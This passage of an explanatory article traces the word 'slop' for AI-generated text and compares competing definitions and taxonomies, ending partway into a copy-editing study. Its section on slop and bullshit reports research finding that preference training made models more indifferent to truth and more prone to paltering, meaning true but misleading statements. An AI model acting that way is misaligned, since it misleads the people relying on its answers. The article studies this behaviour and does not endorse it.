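# AI "slop" in text: definitions, taxonomies and the effects of fluent but unhelpful writing

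## Where the word "slop" comes from and what it is applied to

Slop is the common name for AI-generated text that looks competent but has little value for its reader. The word also applies to images and video, and most dictionary definitions cover all media. People disagree about its exact meaning. Some use it for poor text, some for text that nobody asked for, and a growing number for anything a machine wrote.

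In a small example from April 2025, the software developer Simon Willison typed an invented phrase, "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", into Google, followed by the word "meaning". Google displayed an AI-written explanation above the search results. According to the explanation, "a swan is used as a symbol of something small, harmless, and insignificant", and the lesson is that "sometimes, we need to accept that certain events are simply beyond our control". It included two links to unrelated pages.

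The answer is grammatical and has the tone of a reference book. But anyone who types such a query wants to know what people mean by a saying, and the useful reply was that this one doesn't seem to exist. Apart from the false assumption that it does, the answer contains only the observation that swans are small and hurricanes are large, which the reader already knew.

### From mud and pig feed to internet slang

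According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste fed to pigs in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. Those dates are rough, since *Ask LLOG* (June 2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a complaint about the "nauseous Slop" of distillers and brewers from a 1747 essay written on behalf of pigs. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, trace the word further back, to about 1400 and an Old English word for dung, though Merriam-Webster's dictionary lists its origin as uncertain.

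"Slop" has also long been a word for bad writing. Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year* (2024) dates this use to the mid-nineteenth century at the latest, when it referred to overly sentimental literature. A commenter at Language Log found a book reviewer complaining in 1897 that Americans, when they were not "reading slop", read whatever London approved of.

Online use of the word started on anonymous message boards. Li and Banks searched archives of one of them, 4chan, and found no use before February 2010. Over the following decade, posters applied it to films and other entertainment that they thought lazy and interchangeable. The journalist Max Read, in *What is "slop," exactly?*, traces the slang's distant origin to "goyslop", an antisemitic joke about processed food that 4chan users coined in 2016. The earlier examples are evidence against the joke being the source of the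 metaphor, and the Language Log post favours animal feed. The joke may still have helped turn "-slop" into a suffix that people attach to almost anything.

### How the word became attached to AI

The AI sense seems to have appeared in 2022, after the release of the first popular image generators, in comments on 4chan, YouTube and the programmers' forum Hacker News. That is the account in The Star's *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. By January 2024 a writer in Rolling Stone could gloss "synthetic information" as the fancy term for AI-generated slop, an early use that O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, reported to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. That spring Google was trying out AI-written answers at the top of its search pages, and One Man and His Blog's *An unstoppable tide of server-generated slop* (2024) quotes a user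 of X who objected to "a wall of LLM slop" filling half the screen. (LLM stands for large language model.)

On 6 May 2024, a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" wrote on X that "slop" was becoming "the term for unwanted AI generated content", much as "spam" had become the term for unwanted email. Two days later, Willison (2024) refined the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*: "Not all promotional content is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop." He argued that the word fits text that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see sight.

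Willison uses language models a great deal, as he says in the same essay, but he objects to giving other people machine output without reading it first. He hoped that naming this behaviour would change it. Willison (2024) told the Guardian later that month that before "spam" entered general use, it wasn't clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing was bad behaviour. He has never claimed to have coined "slop", and told the Times that he might have been "quite late to the party".

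Google launched its AI summaries across the United States that same May, and one of them suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. The Times article followed in June. Adam Aleksic, the linguist in that article, later argued in *the linguistic observer effect* that the article itself pushed the word into general use, since the Washington Post and Business Insider were using it within two weeks. The timing fits his argument, but Google's mistakes were in the news in the same weeks, so we can't separate the two causes by timing alone.

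Oxford shortlisted "slop" for its Word of the Year in November 2024, reporting that its use for the output of language models had risen 332% that year, presumably from a low base. The winner was "brain rot". Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in June 2025. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" as its word of the year that November, and The Economist and Merriam-Webster chose "slop" soon after. The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" on 9 January 2026, in a vote by more than three hundred members and guests. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, notes that the society had considered "AI slop" a year earlier. By 2025 speakers could say "slop" alone and expect listeners to understand that they meant AI output.

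### What the dictionaries count as slop

Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality" that someone makes with AI, usually in bulk. This definition covers quality and quantity, but not whether anyone wanted the content. Willison's later short definition leaves out quality and applies to AI-generated content that is both "unrequested and unreviewed". Oxford's definition includes elements of both, requiring material that people distribute in "an indiscriminate or intrusive way" and that readers regard as "low quality, inauthentic, or inaccurate". Cambridge's definition requires only very low-quality content on the internet, "especially" when AI made it, so content made by people can also count.

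These definitions classify some cases differently. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts in a Reddit debating forum to test whether the comments could change people's minds. Some of the comments included invented life stories. Willison called this "grade A slop", objecting to the imposition on people who were arguing in good faith. Yet the researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them, so the experiment doesn't meet the half of his definition that requires content to be unreviewed. Comments good enough to compete in a debate are not obviously of low quality either. If a student asks a chatbot for an essay and gets three pages of padding, the result fits Merriam-Webster's definition rather well but doesn't fit Willison's, because the student asked for it.

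Scholars have offered their own definitions of slop, and *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists "superficial competence" as one of its typical features. Everyday use of the word has grown faster than these definitions. In text alone, people now apply it to junk e-books in public library catalogues, automated replies on social media, office reports that waste colleagues' time ("workslop") and, as *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) documents, contributions to software projects. Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026) collects dozens of related coinages, including "slopper", for a person who asks a chatbot before doing anything, and "trendslop", for a model's habit of giving the fashionable answer instead of analysing the situation.

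### How a language model writes

A language model is a system trained to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a high probability and "Tuesday" gets almost none. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An essay comes out one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

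p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the bar means "given". To train the model, developers run it over a very large amount of mostly human writing and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Grammar and the usual form of a news report or a dictionary entry help with prediction, so the model learns both. Facts help too, which is why these systems get so much right. But where the model has no fact to draw on, some continuations are still more likely than others. Google's answer about the swan, for example, follows the familiar form of an explanation of a proverb.

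A model straight from this stage continues text and does not dependably answer questions. Developers therefore add preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate more highly. Raters, or other models imitating raters, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second system, a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A common formula links scores to choices:

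P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, people should choose it about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and learn from the comparisons directly.

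So the score reflects what raters tend to like. A rater with a few minutes and no background in the subject can judge tone and layout much more easily than truth. Read blames this stage for what he calls "safe, boring, homogenized output", though he argues from the incentives of raters and companies rather than from experimental evidence.

Language models have made fluent prose weaker evidence that the writer knows the subject. A clear, orderly page about liver disease used to take someone an afternoon to write, and that person had usually read something about the disease. Fluency was never proof of knowledge, but it took enough effort to be some evidence of it. A language model produces an equally smooth page in seconds, even about a proverb that doesn't exist. Thane Ruthenis, whom Willison quotes, found that summaries from Deep Research, an AI research tool, seemed "so information-dense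 and intelligent" at first, but that most of the content turned out to be slop.

The Oxford scholar Sandra Wachter and two co-authors call one version of the problem "careless speech", meaning confident output with subtle errors and oversimplifications. Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* reports their view that language models are "incidental truth tellers", built to reproduce human speech realistically and right only as a by-product. That 2024 view is too strong for current systems, which developers also train on problems with checkable answers. Still, a paragraph's polish is weak evidence that its contents are correct.

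### Slop, hallucination, spam and disinformation

Whether AI wrote a text, whether the text is good and whether it burdens the person who receives it are separate questions. Plenty of AI-written text is welcome. In August 2024 Willison wanted to read a Google research paper that existed only as a PDF, so he used Google's Gemini model to convert it to a web page, and he shared the link with a note explaining what it was. Within hours the page was the third result in a Google search for the paper's title. Its text hadn't changed, but it was now likely to reach people looking for the paper itself, who could land on a copy that nobody had fully checked. Willison added a tag to keep the page out of search indexes and called it "unverified AI slop".

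A hallucination is a statement that a model has made up. Slop can contain hallucinations, but either can occur without the other. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that was slop and also credited real authors with books they never wrote. The section came from an outside company, and nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed it. A useful ten-page report with one invented date contains a hallucination but isn't slop. A science teacher on Reddit complained that AI-generated lesson slides left out tested material and repeated "the same handful of sentences rephrased", but didn't complain of false statements.

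Even the term "hallucination" is unclear in some cases. In December 2024 Google's summary presented a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* as real and gave a release date, using information from a fan-fiction site. Some readers objected when Willison called this a hallucination, because the model had faithfully summarised a bad source. He agreed about the model but argued that the search system as a whole was still making untrue statements about the world.

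Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, usually meant to sell something, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In July 2025 Kyle Kingsbury, who helps to run an online community, suspected that a market research firm or its subcontractor was using a language model to write plausible applications for accounts, then posting text that linked to the firm's reports. If he was right, the posts were both spam and slop, a combination Willison had proposed calling "slom". The Ottawa travel guide is slop but not spam, because nobody sent it to anyone.

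Disinformation is defined by the intent to deceive. By late 2024, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight. Most were clickbait farms run for advertising revenue. But NewsGuard also pointed to 170 sites in a Russian disinformation network that ran no advertisements and seemed to exist only to spread propaganda. The owner of a clickbait farm can be indifferent to whether a story is true, while a propagandist needs people to believe a particular falsehood. Wachter thinks errors that come from indifference can be harder to catch, because they serve no agenda and a reader watching for lies has no pattern to look for.

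### Slop without AI

People wrote slop long before language models did. Deni Ellis Béchard's *The Slop Cycle*, in Scientific American, compares today's slop with the output of Grub Street, the district of early eighteenth-century London where poor writers produced pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for whoever would pay. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 used "grubstreet" as a term for "mean production", though Johnson had earned his own early living there, and Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. Librarians already called low-effort e-books "vendor slurry" before language models began writing them.

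Read's definition of slop is the least tied to AI. He suggests that slop is anything its makers have "fully optimized" for easy production and consumption until it has no character left, including formulaic film scripts and look-alike cars. He also sees a problem with this definition, since nobody minds that every manufacturer makes more or less the same hammer.

Usage is also drifting in the opposite direction, towards "slop" as shorthand for all AI output, whatever its quality. Béchard thinks this is a mistake, because a word applied to everything can't help people pick out what deserves to be kept. He grants that the economics have changed since Grub Street, where writers had to earn a living and printers had to buy paper. Slop now costs almost nothing to make, but readers still spend attention on it and are left unsure what they are looking at.

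## Competing definitions: poor quality, little effort or an unfair burden

Merriam-Webster defines slop by its quality, while Willison defines it by whether anyone asked for it or checked it. Scholars who have tried to improve on these definitions have mostly added effort as a criterion, comparing how little work went into a text with the work it appears to contain or the work it demands from a reader. They disagree about whether low effort matters in itself or only because somebody else has to make up for it.

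### A look of skill

In *Why Slop Matters*, Cody Kommers and eight co-authors doubt that anyone will find a strict definition of slop. They treat it as a "family resemblance" concept, meaning that most slop has most of a set of typical properties, but no single property has to be common to all of it.

They propose three properties of slop. The first is superficial competence. The text shows a skill that would normally take expertise, but has little substance, craft or intention to communicate behind it, as in AI-written office memos with good grammar. The second is asymmetric effort. A quick request produces something that would have taken far more work without AI, though the person may still put in some effort, such as trying several prompts to get the right sloppy effect. The third is mass producibility. Slop fits a system that makes and distributes content for a mass audience, but a piece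 meant for one person can qualify if the same process could produce any number of others.

In their account, slop also varies in instrumental utility (whether someone made it for a particular task), personalization and surrealism (how far it exaggerates familiar themes into absurdity). A weekly status report, for example, is written for a task and is neither personal nor surreal. A bedtime story in which the listener's father fights a dragon might be both personal and surreal.

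Such a loose description suits a category that includes both cat videos and quarterly reports, but it's less useful for settling disputes. If a memo reads well and took ten seconds to make, people will argue about whether it lacks substance, and Kommers and colleagues leave measuring substance to future research.

### Who does the missing work

In March 2026 Willison (2026) shared a popular definition of slop from a Bluesky user who posts as Neurotica: it "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". Neurotica gave the example of a co-worker who disrespects the value of the recipient's time by sending raw output from Google's Gemini model. Furze wrote in *The Effort Economy of Slop* that the definition clarified an idea he had been thinking about for a couple of years, about how the effort of making something relates to the burden on whoever has to make sense of it.

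If slop is text that takes longer to read than someone spent producing it, the definition has to count only one reader's time. If it counted all readers' time, a novel that took 4,000 hours to write and takes ten hours to read would become slop with its 401st reader. But even with one reader, the definition covers almost anything a language model writes in response to a short request, including an excellent answer, because asking takes seconds and reading takes minutes. It leaves out what the reader gets in return. Someone who spends five minutes on a text and saves an hour has no reason to mind that it was quick to make.

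The formula doesn't account for the burden on the recipient in the co-worker example. The recipient didn't choose the exchange, and has to work out which parts of the text are right because the sender hasn't. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, an unsigned literature review, reports that the writer Cory Doctorow calls this "nonconsensual slopping" and regards it as an attempt to get unpaid labour out of a stranger.

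In a draft article dated 6 September 2026, Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, include the same complaint in a fuller definition. They define slop as output from a generative, probabilistic system that took little effort, "asymmetrically burdens recipients" and tends to damage the cultural field it enters. ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026) describes the definition in detail.

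The first element, negligible exertion, concerns how much thought, revision and judgment went into the output. Asymmetrical imposition means that the recipient makes up the shortfall by reading twice, filling gaps and correcting errors that the sender didn't bother to look for. Domain degradation is the damage that such output does, at scale and over time, to the practices of the field that receives it, such as research or office work. Each element is a matter of degree, so a text can be more or less sloppy. Poor quality is not one of the elements, so, as ComplexDiscovery explains, the definition can cover a polished report that nobody will vouch for without covering a clumsy first draft.

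Silbey and Hartzog also discuss cases they want to exclude. AI-generated earthquake alerts meet the first two conditions, because they take no human effort and recipients spend time evaluating them. They don't meet the third, because they can improve earthquake science. Silbey and Hartzog exclude live translation at low-stakes gatherings too, even though it is sometimes wrong.

But the third element still depends on quality, which Silbey and Hartzog in effect judge for the practice as a whole rather than for each text. Earthquake alerts help their field because they are mostly right and nobody could have written them in time by hand. If most of them were false, people would learn to ignore them and the field would suffer.

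### Sorting slop by form and goal

Alexios Mantzarlis, who reports on online deception for Indicator, intended his taxonomy as a tool for regulators and the staff who police social media. *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* (Mantzarlis, 2025) divides slop by form and purpose, and a Columbia University report, *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), reproduces the resulting two-by-two grid. "Expressive" slop is openly artificial, and its creators usually label it. "Deceptive" slop lacks these signals and may fool someone who scrolls past quickly. The purpose can be social or political, to change minds, or economic, to scam people or build an audience for advertisements and subscriptions.

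Most of Mantzarlis's examples are videos, but he thinks the grid applies equally to text. A content farm's articles are deceptive and economic, and the ad-free Russian propaganda sites that NewsGuard found are deceptive and political. "Yas Gaspadar", a chatbot that the Belarusian opposition put forward as a virtual election candidate, would be expressive and political. An opposition figure joked that it could speak freely without risking arrest. Weedon and colleagues cite it as an example of content that people may dismiss as slop too quickly.

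The grid doesn't clearly cover the co-worker with the Gemini output, who is neither campaigning nor selling anything. Weedon and colleagues add that it omits creative purposes and that intent is hard to establish at scale. The grid is most useful for choosing countermeasures to material that people already agree to call slop.

### What Reddit users mean by it

Li and Banks started from ordinary usage instead. They searched six Reddit forums for the phrase "AI slop" and collected 516 posts and comments written between January 2023 and early October 2025. One researcher coded each idea and grouped the codes into themes, and the two then reorganised the groups together. A post could fall under more than one theme.

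The largest theme, with 305 items, was "constitutional defects", or faults in the content itself. Another 110 fell under "algorithmic overreach", which included complaints that platforms kept showing slop to people who had asked not to see it. "User resistance" (103) covered blocking, boycotts and attempts to work out whom to blame. "Entertainment outcomes" (80) included 68 items in which people enjoyed slop, sometimes guiltily, and a few in which it made them miss the older internet.

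Li and Banks use these themes to define slop as AI-generated content that has constitutional defects, that audiences argue about and that platforms encourage in pursuit of engagement and revenue. They offer this definition only for visual slop. Their material is mostly about images and video, from forums they chose because people discuss visual content there. The most common defect in their data was visual, such as merged bodies and distorted faces. Factual distortion, which also applies easily to text, accounted for 39 items. The definition would also exclude much of what office workers complain about, because platforms don't promote bad memos and readers may never argue about them in public.

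For text, the study is more useful as evidence of how people reason about the label. In 35 items, people objected to where the content came from, in some cases only because a machine had made it. Commenters liked one image's message about accepting transgender children but still wanted a human artist to redraw it. Other users defended AI content they enjoyed by denying that it was slop. Two people could agree about every feature of a picture and still disagree about whether it is slop if one uses the word for origin and the other for poor quality.

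### Five test cases

Four of the definitions agree about a content-farm article generated to attract search traffic, but they disagree about more ordinary cases. Silbey and Hartzog themselves give the verdict on earthquake alerts, and the other verdicts follow from the wording of each definition.

| Case | Low quality, usually in bulk (Merriam-Webster) | Superficial competence, asymmetric effort, mass producibility | Negligible exertion, imposition, domain degradation (Silbey and Hartzog) | More effort to consume than to produce |
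|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clumsy draft by a person | No, because no AI was involved | No, because no AI was involved | No, because no AI was involved | No, because writing it took longer than reading it |
| A polished AI report that nobody checked | Only if the contents are poor | Only if it lacks substance | Yes, if such reports harm the field | Yes |
| An automatic earthquake bulletin | No | No, because it has substance | No, because the field benefits | Yes |
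| A padded chatbot answer that the reader asked for | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because nobody imposed it | Yes |
| A mass-produced search-bait article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clumsy draft doesn't count as slop mainly because three of the definitions require AI. The marketing writer Seth Godin doesn't accept that requirement. His *AI slop* (2026) describes a 400-page science fiction novel whose author proudly declares that no AI was involved. Godin read two pages, found the writing overwrought and the dialogue banal, and called the book slop. He thinks people should ask who approved a text rather than who made it. He also says slop happens when someone who should know better stops trying, which may be unfair to this author. Four hundred bad pages can take years of effort, so the novel could be slop under a definition based on quality but not under one based on effort.

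The definitions disagree most sharply about the unchecked report if it turns out to be correct. Anyone who judges only the text then has little to object to. Silbey and Hartzog still have an objection, because the recipient couldn't know the report was correct and had to either check it or take a risk that the sender should have dealt with. Whether the report is slop therefore depends on whether we are criticising the text or the sender's conduct.

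The padded answer is poor text, but the person who made little effort also has to read it, and they can ask for a shorter version. If they forward it unread to a colleague, the same text starts to meet Silbey and Hartzog's conditions.

Only the one-line definition counts the bulletin as slop, which is a good reason not to take that definition literally. Silbey and Hartzog's definition requires a generative, probabilistic system, so it excludes a bulletin that ordinary software fills in from a template.

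### Slop and bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* gave philosophers a term for some of this. It defines bullshit as speech or writing that someone produces with indifference to the truth. Bullshitters differ in this from liars, who care about the truth because they want to lead someone away from it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit "need not be false", but that bullshitters do have to deceive us about their "enterprise", or what they are really up to.

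The Language Log post concerns a 2024 philosophy paper of the same title, which applies Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to language models. Deceiving people about what you are doing seems to require intentions, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. Philosophers have therefore separated "soft" bullshit, which is plain indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to truth, and finds that preference training was associated with greater indifference. "Paltering", or making true but misleading statements, became more frequent and more harmful after this training. A salesman palters if he lists an investment fund's good years and leaves out the bad ones.

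Bullshit and slop overlap, but bullshit is about a speaker's attitude to the truth, while slop is mostly about what a reader gets for the effort of reading. A padded answer made entirely of carefully checked facts is still slop on several definitions, though it's hardly bullshit. Bullshit also doesn't require a computer, since a politician can produce it while improvising an answer.

Someone who sends an AI-generated report as their own work implies that they have read it and thought about it. If they haven't, they have misled the recipient about what they did, even if every sentence in the report is true. This judgment doesn't depend on the model's intentions.

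### Mediocrity, demand and kitsch

Some critics think the discussion wrongly treats slop as new. Francesco D'Isa, in an essay for The Philosophical Salon, argues that most of what people make has always been slop. Roman workshops churned out standardised statues of Aphrodite, and later painters sold repeated views of Venice to wealthy travellers. He sees a double standard in calling clichés convention when artists repeat them but corruption when a machine does. Béchard's history in Scientific American makes a similar case. Cheap printed ballads and chapbooks included plenty of drivel but inspired writers from Shakespeare to Coleridge, and the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas open by 1908 showed a lot of rubbish but helped build the film industry.

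MINT Research replies that paper, typesetting and distribution used to limit how much bad writing anyone could put out. Generating one more AI text costs almost nothing, and tailoring it to a particular reader is also cheap. D'Isa's history is a good answer to the claim that only machines make junk, but it does little to answer the complaint about effort, because a Roman sculptor still had to carve each Aphrodite, which limited how many could be made.

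Kommers and colleagues make a more ambitious defence. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, because each of us would enjoy things too specialised to be worth the cost of making. AI brings that cost close to zero. For example, a child would love a video of their own father dancing wildly in his underwear, but the father probably won't make one. They also compare slop with kitsch. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures as formulaic substitutes for real culture. Both have since become respected, the songs as the Great American Songbook and the pictures in a museum devoted to Rockwell.

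Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that the dancing video isn't slop by Kommers and colleagues' own description, because it has an audience of one and communicates a particular joke the child has in mind. The first point is weak, since the description allows for personal content that could be mass-produced, but the second is harder to answer. Nishal and colleagues also argue that platforms create much of the demand by designing their services to keep people consuming, and they notice that nobody in the example asks the father. The comparison with kitsch relies on critics having been wrong before, which would equally support rehabilitating spam. Kitsch also gave people shared objects to talk about, which a video for one child doesn't.

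The argument from demand has a further problem when applied to text written at work. *Why Slop Matters* mentions employees who generate banal deliverables and scientists who use AI to publish one incremental advance after another. These texts meet the producer's need to have something to hand in, but the reader may have wanted a shorter report or no report at all.

### A word that carries its own verdict

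Sag (2026), in *The unwritten and the unread*, objects that Silbey and Hartzog's definition assumes what it should show. If slop is whatever burdens recipients and degrades a field, then slop is bad by definition. The hard part is deciding whether a particular use of AI will have these effects, and Sag doesn't see how to identify "domain degradation" before deciding whether the use is good or bad. The damage is also cumulative, so a single author may be unable to judge it.

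Silbey and Hartzog say openly that their definition is normative, but it can still be useful. As MINT Research points out, people find "negligence" and "exploitation" useful even though those words also condemn what they describe. The review recommends the approach that the philosopher A. W. Eaton brought to debates about pornography, which is to narrow the category, state how it is supposed to cause harm, and treat the remedy as a separate question. Domain degradation would then be a testable prediction about a field, for instance that editors will receive more submissions than they can read. With this approach, however, we often couldn't classify a single document on the day it arrives.

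Sag also doubts that effort is equally valuable in every setting. A personal letter matters partly because somebody took the time to write it, and using a machine to lift heavy things makes sense at work but defeats the purpose of going to the gym. He discusses the legal scholar John McGinnis, who defends extensive use of AI in scholarship, arguing that "unaided labor is a means, not the end". But McGinnis expects authors to verify their claims and stand behind their judgments. Silbey and Hartzog count judgment and revision as exertion, so they and McGinnis may not disagree much about an article that its author has properly checked.

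At a meeting held by Columbia in March 2026, twenty people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy debated whether "slop" should be a pejorative term, but didn't settle the question. Some preferred a neutral definition, because material that others dismiss as slop can be valuable to the people who make or enjoy it. Others argued that a pejorative word helps flag problems that platforms and policymakers face. Weedon and colleagues compare this to research on persuasion, where some scholars separate good persuasion from bad manipulation and others study all changes of mind under one neutral term.

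Participants also disagreed about scope. One group drew a "Slop Funnel" that runs from creative AI content, through low-quality slop, to deliberately harmful material and finally to things like scams and harassment. Several participants thought its emphasis on what algorithms spread was too narrow, since a poor work product wastes an employee's time even if no algorithm promotes it. They worried about defining the problem by what platforms can most easily measure. Weedon and colleagues' diagram lists workslop as an example of slop, but their text places it outside the definition they mostly used.

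A blunter objection is that the word is too vague to keep. Belshaw, in *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, quotes Manoel Horta Ribeiro arguing against each property that Kommers and colleagues propose. Horta Ribeiro says that what looks skilled or effortless changes over time. Phone cameras and editing apps also made competent-looking work easier, and we don't call the results slop. He thinks someone who took a 2026 language model back to 2019 could probably become an award-winning writer. People were mass-producing low-effort videos before generative AI, too. He concludes that the term "collapses too many different phenomena into a single sneer".

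He is right that the baseline moves, but so does the baseline for many useful words, such as "expensive". The complaint about lumping things together is more serious, and both Mantzarlis and the Columbia report illustrate it with "fake news". Mantzarlis recalls that the term first described sensational headlines that people knew were false and posted as news for easy profit. It became a catch-all, and Donald Trump used it to attack mainstream media. Weedon and colleagues fear that if "slop" comes to cover spam, political messaging, experimental art and anything a reader finds ugly, measures against it will look arbitrary or biased.

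Mantzarlis responded by keeping the word and dividing up what it covers. Some evidence suggests that this can work for text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) found that yes-or-no judgments of slop were somewhat subjective but were related to more specific qualities such as relevance and coherence.

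## A taxonomy built from experts' answers and tested by professional editors

Most definitions of slop lack a procedure for applying them. Shaib and colleagues tried to provide one in a study released in September 2025 and since revised. They asked experts what makes text sloppy, turned the answers into a list of faults, and paid professional copy-editors to look for those faults in news articles and answers to search queries.

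### What the experts said

Nineteen people answered the survey. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, three in machine learning, two in engineering, two in linguistics and one in philosophy. All but one had at least three years' experience in their field. Fourteen used language models more than twice a week, but only 11 had come across "slop" as a word for AI content. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what irritates informed users about machine-written text than of what the public means by "slop".

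The survey asked the experts to define slop and to name the characteristics of text they associate with it. Shaib and colleagues collected recurring ideas, or "codes", from the answers until no new ones appeared. They then merged overlapping codes, such as vagueness and low information density. The final list has eleven codes under three themes: information utility (what the reader gets from the text), information quality (whether it is accurate and takes a suitable point of view) and style quality (how it reads).

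Nine experts mentioned relevance, more than any other quality. Seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition, but only one mentioned needlessly complex words. A code's inclusion in the list doesn't mean the experts in general thought it important.

Some of the experts also described slop written by people. One had in mind marketing copy and rambling prose that badly needed editing before publication. This expert wouldn't call a first draft slop, but objected to the "brazen publishing" of material that wastes a reader's time. Another thought that sloppy notes or student writing could be a useful stage in an author's work. Like Silbey and Hartzog's definition, these answers are partly about what the writer did with the text. The taxonomy has no code for that, and a copy-editor who sees only the text couldn't apply one.

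Tuhin Chakrabarty, who worked on the slop study, had earlier helped to build a list of faults from writers' corrections to machine-written paragraphs. The list, in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), included categories such as cliché, awkward phrasing, redundant exposition and lack of specific detail. The slop taxonomy is similar but adds two criteria that matter more outside creative writing: whether the text is true and whether it answers what the reader asked.

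### The eleven codes

The examples in this table, some shortened or paraphrased, come from the guide that Shaib and colleagues gave the copy-editors. The third column shows how many of the 19 experts mentioned each quality.

| Theme | Code | Experts | What an editor marks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | 5 | Many words with little information, or statements that would fit almost any context | "In today's fast-paced modern world of cutting-edge technology and innovation…" |
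| Information utility | Relevance | 9 | Content that doesn't address the question or serve the purpose of the text | Someone asks how to improve a marathon time and learns that running is good for the heart |
| Information quality | Factuality | 7 | False, invented or misleading claims | A named Harvard researcher who doesn't exist, or who never published the research described |
| Information quality | Bias | 2 | A one-sided claim, or a missing point of view where the text needs one | "The economic policy changes of 2023 were universally beneficial." |
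| Style quality | Repetition | 7 | The same words or statements again, with nothing added | "The project was a success. The team accomplished their goals successfully." |
| Style quality | Templatedness | 2 | The same sentence pattern, layout or stock transition again and again | Three researchers in a row, each introduced by name, job and university |
| Style quality | Coherence | 6 | Sentences or paragraphs that don't follow from one another | "Polar bears are mammals. Ice cream melts in warm weather." |
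| Style quality | Fluency | 4 | Grammatical language that nobody would naturally use | "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry." |
| Style quality | Verbosity | 5 | Far more words than the content needs | A long, flowery sentence that means "I enjoyed the coffee" |
| Style quality | Word complexity | 1 | Jargon or rare words that don't suit the audience | "Phenolic compounds" in a general article about gardening |
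| Style quality | Tone | 3 | A voice that doesn't suit the occasion, or no voice at all | A personal travel blog: "Visitors may engage in swimming, hiking, or dining at local establishments." |

"Bias" here covers one-sided claims, as in everyday use, but also text that is too neutral for its purpose. The experts who raised bias mostly meant the second fault. Shaib and colleagues give the example of a film review that reports the film's star rating and small budget, as a database entry might, but offers no opinion.

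Some of the codes are hard to separate. The guide describes low density as wordy text that conveys little, and verbosity as too many words for the information conveyed. A missing point of view can count as bias or as a fault of tone. Shaib and colleagues reduced this problem by combining codes for most of their analysis, which left seven. Repetition and templatedness became "structure", while fluency, verbosity, word complexity and tone became a single, rather mixed code, also called "tone".

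### Coding a short answer

Suppose someone asks how to get candle wax out of a carpet and receives this invented answer:

> (1) Candles create a warm and inviting atmosphere in any home. (2) However, removing candle wax from a carpet is a common challenge that involves a number of important considerations. (3) With the right approach, you can approach this challenge with confidence and achieve the right result. (4) First, pour hot water over the wax to dissolve it. (5) Additionally, an iron may be utilised to facilitate the transfer of residual material to an absorbent medium. (6) Ultimately, every method has its advantages, and the best choice depends on your individual needs.

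An editor could code it like this:

| Sentence | Code | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevance | The question was about removing wax, and the reader already owns a candle |
| 2 | Density | With two nouns changed, it could open an answer about almost anything |
| 3 | Repetition | It uses "approach" and "right" twice each and adds nothing to sentence 2 |
| 4 | Factuality | Wax doesn't dissolve in water, and hot water can melt it deeper into the carpet |
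| 5 | Word complexity, verbosity | It means "iron the wax through a paper towel", but a reader has to work that out |
| 6 | Bias | The reader wants a recommendation and gets none |
| 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Templatedness | Each begins with a stock transition |

A version without these faults might read:

Hold a bag of ice on the wax until it hardens, then scrape off what you can with a blunt knife. Lay a paper towel over the rest and press it with a warm iron, without steam. The melted wax soaks into the paper. Keep the iron on its lowest setting, because synthetic carpet can melt.

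The new version has 56 words, down from 86. Anyone could delete sentences 1, 2, 3 and 6 without knowing anything about carpets, but that would leave one piece of bad advice and one instruction that few people could follow. To fix those two sentences, the writer has to know how to remove wax.

The coding involves judgment too. Another editor might mark sentence 6 for density, since it says little, or for tone, since it sounds like a brochure. Both editors would have found a fault in the same sentence, but their different codes would count as a disagreement.

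### How the editors worked

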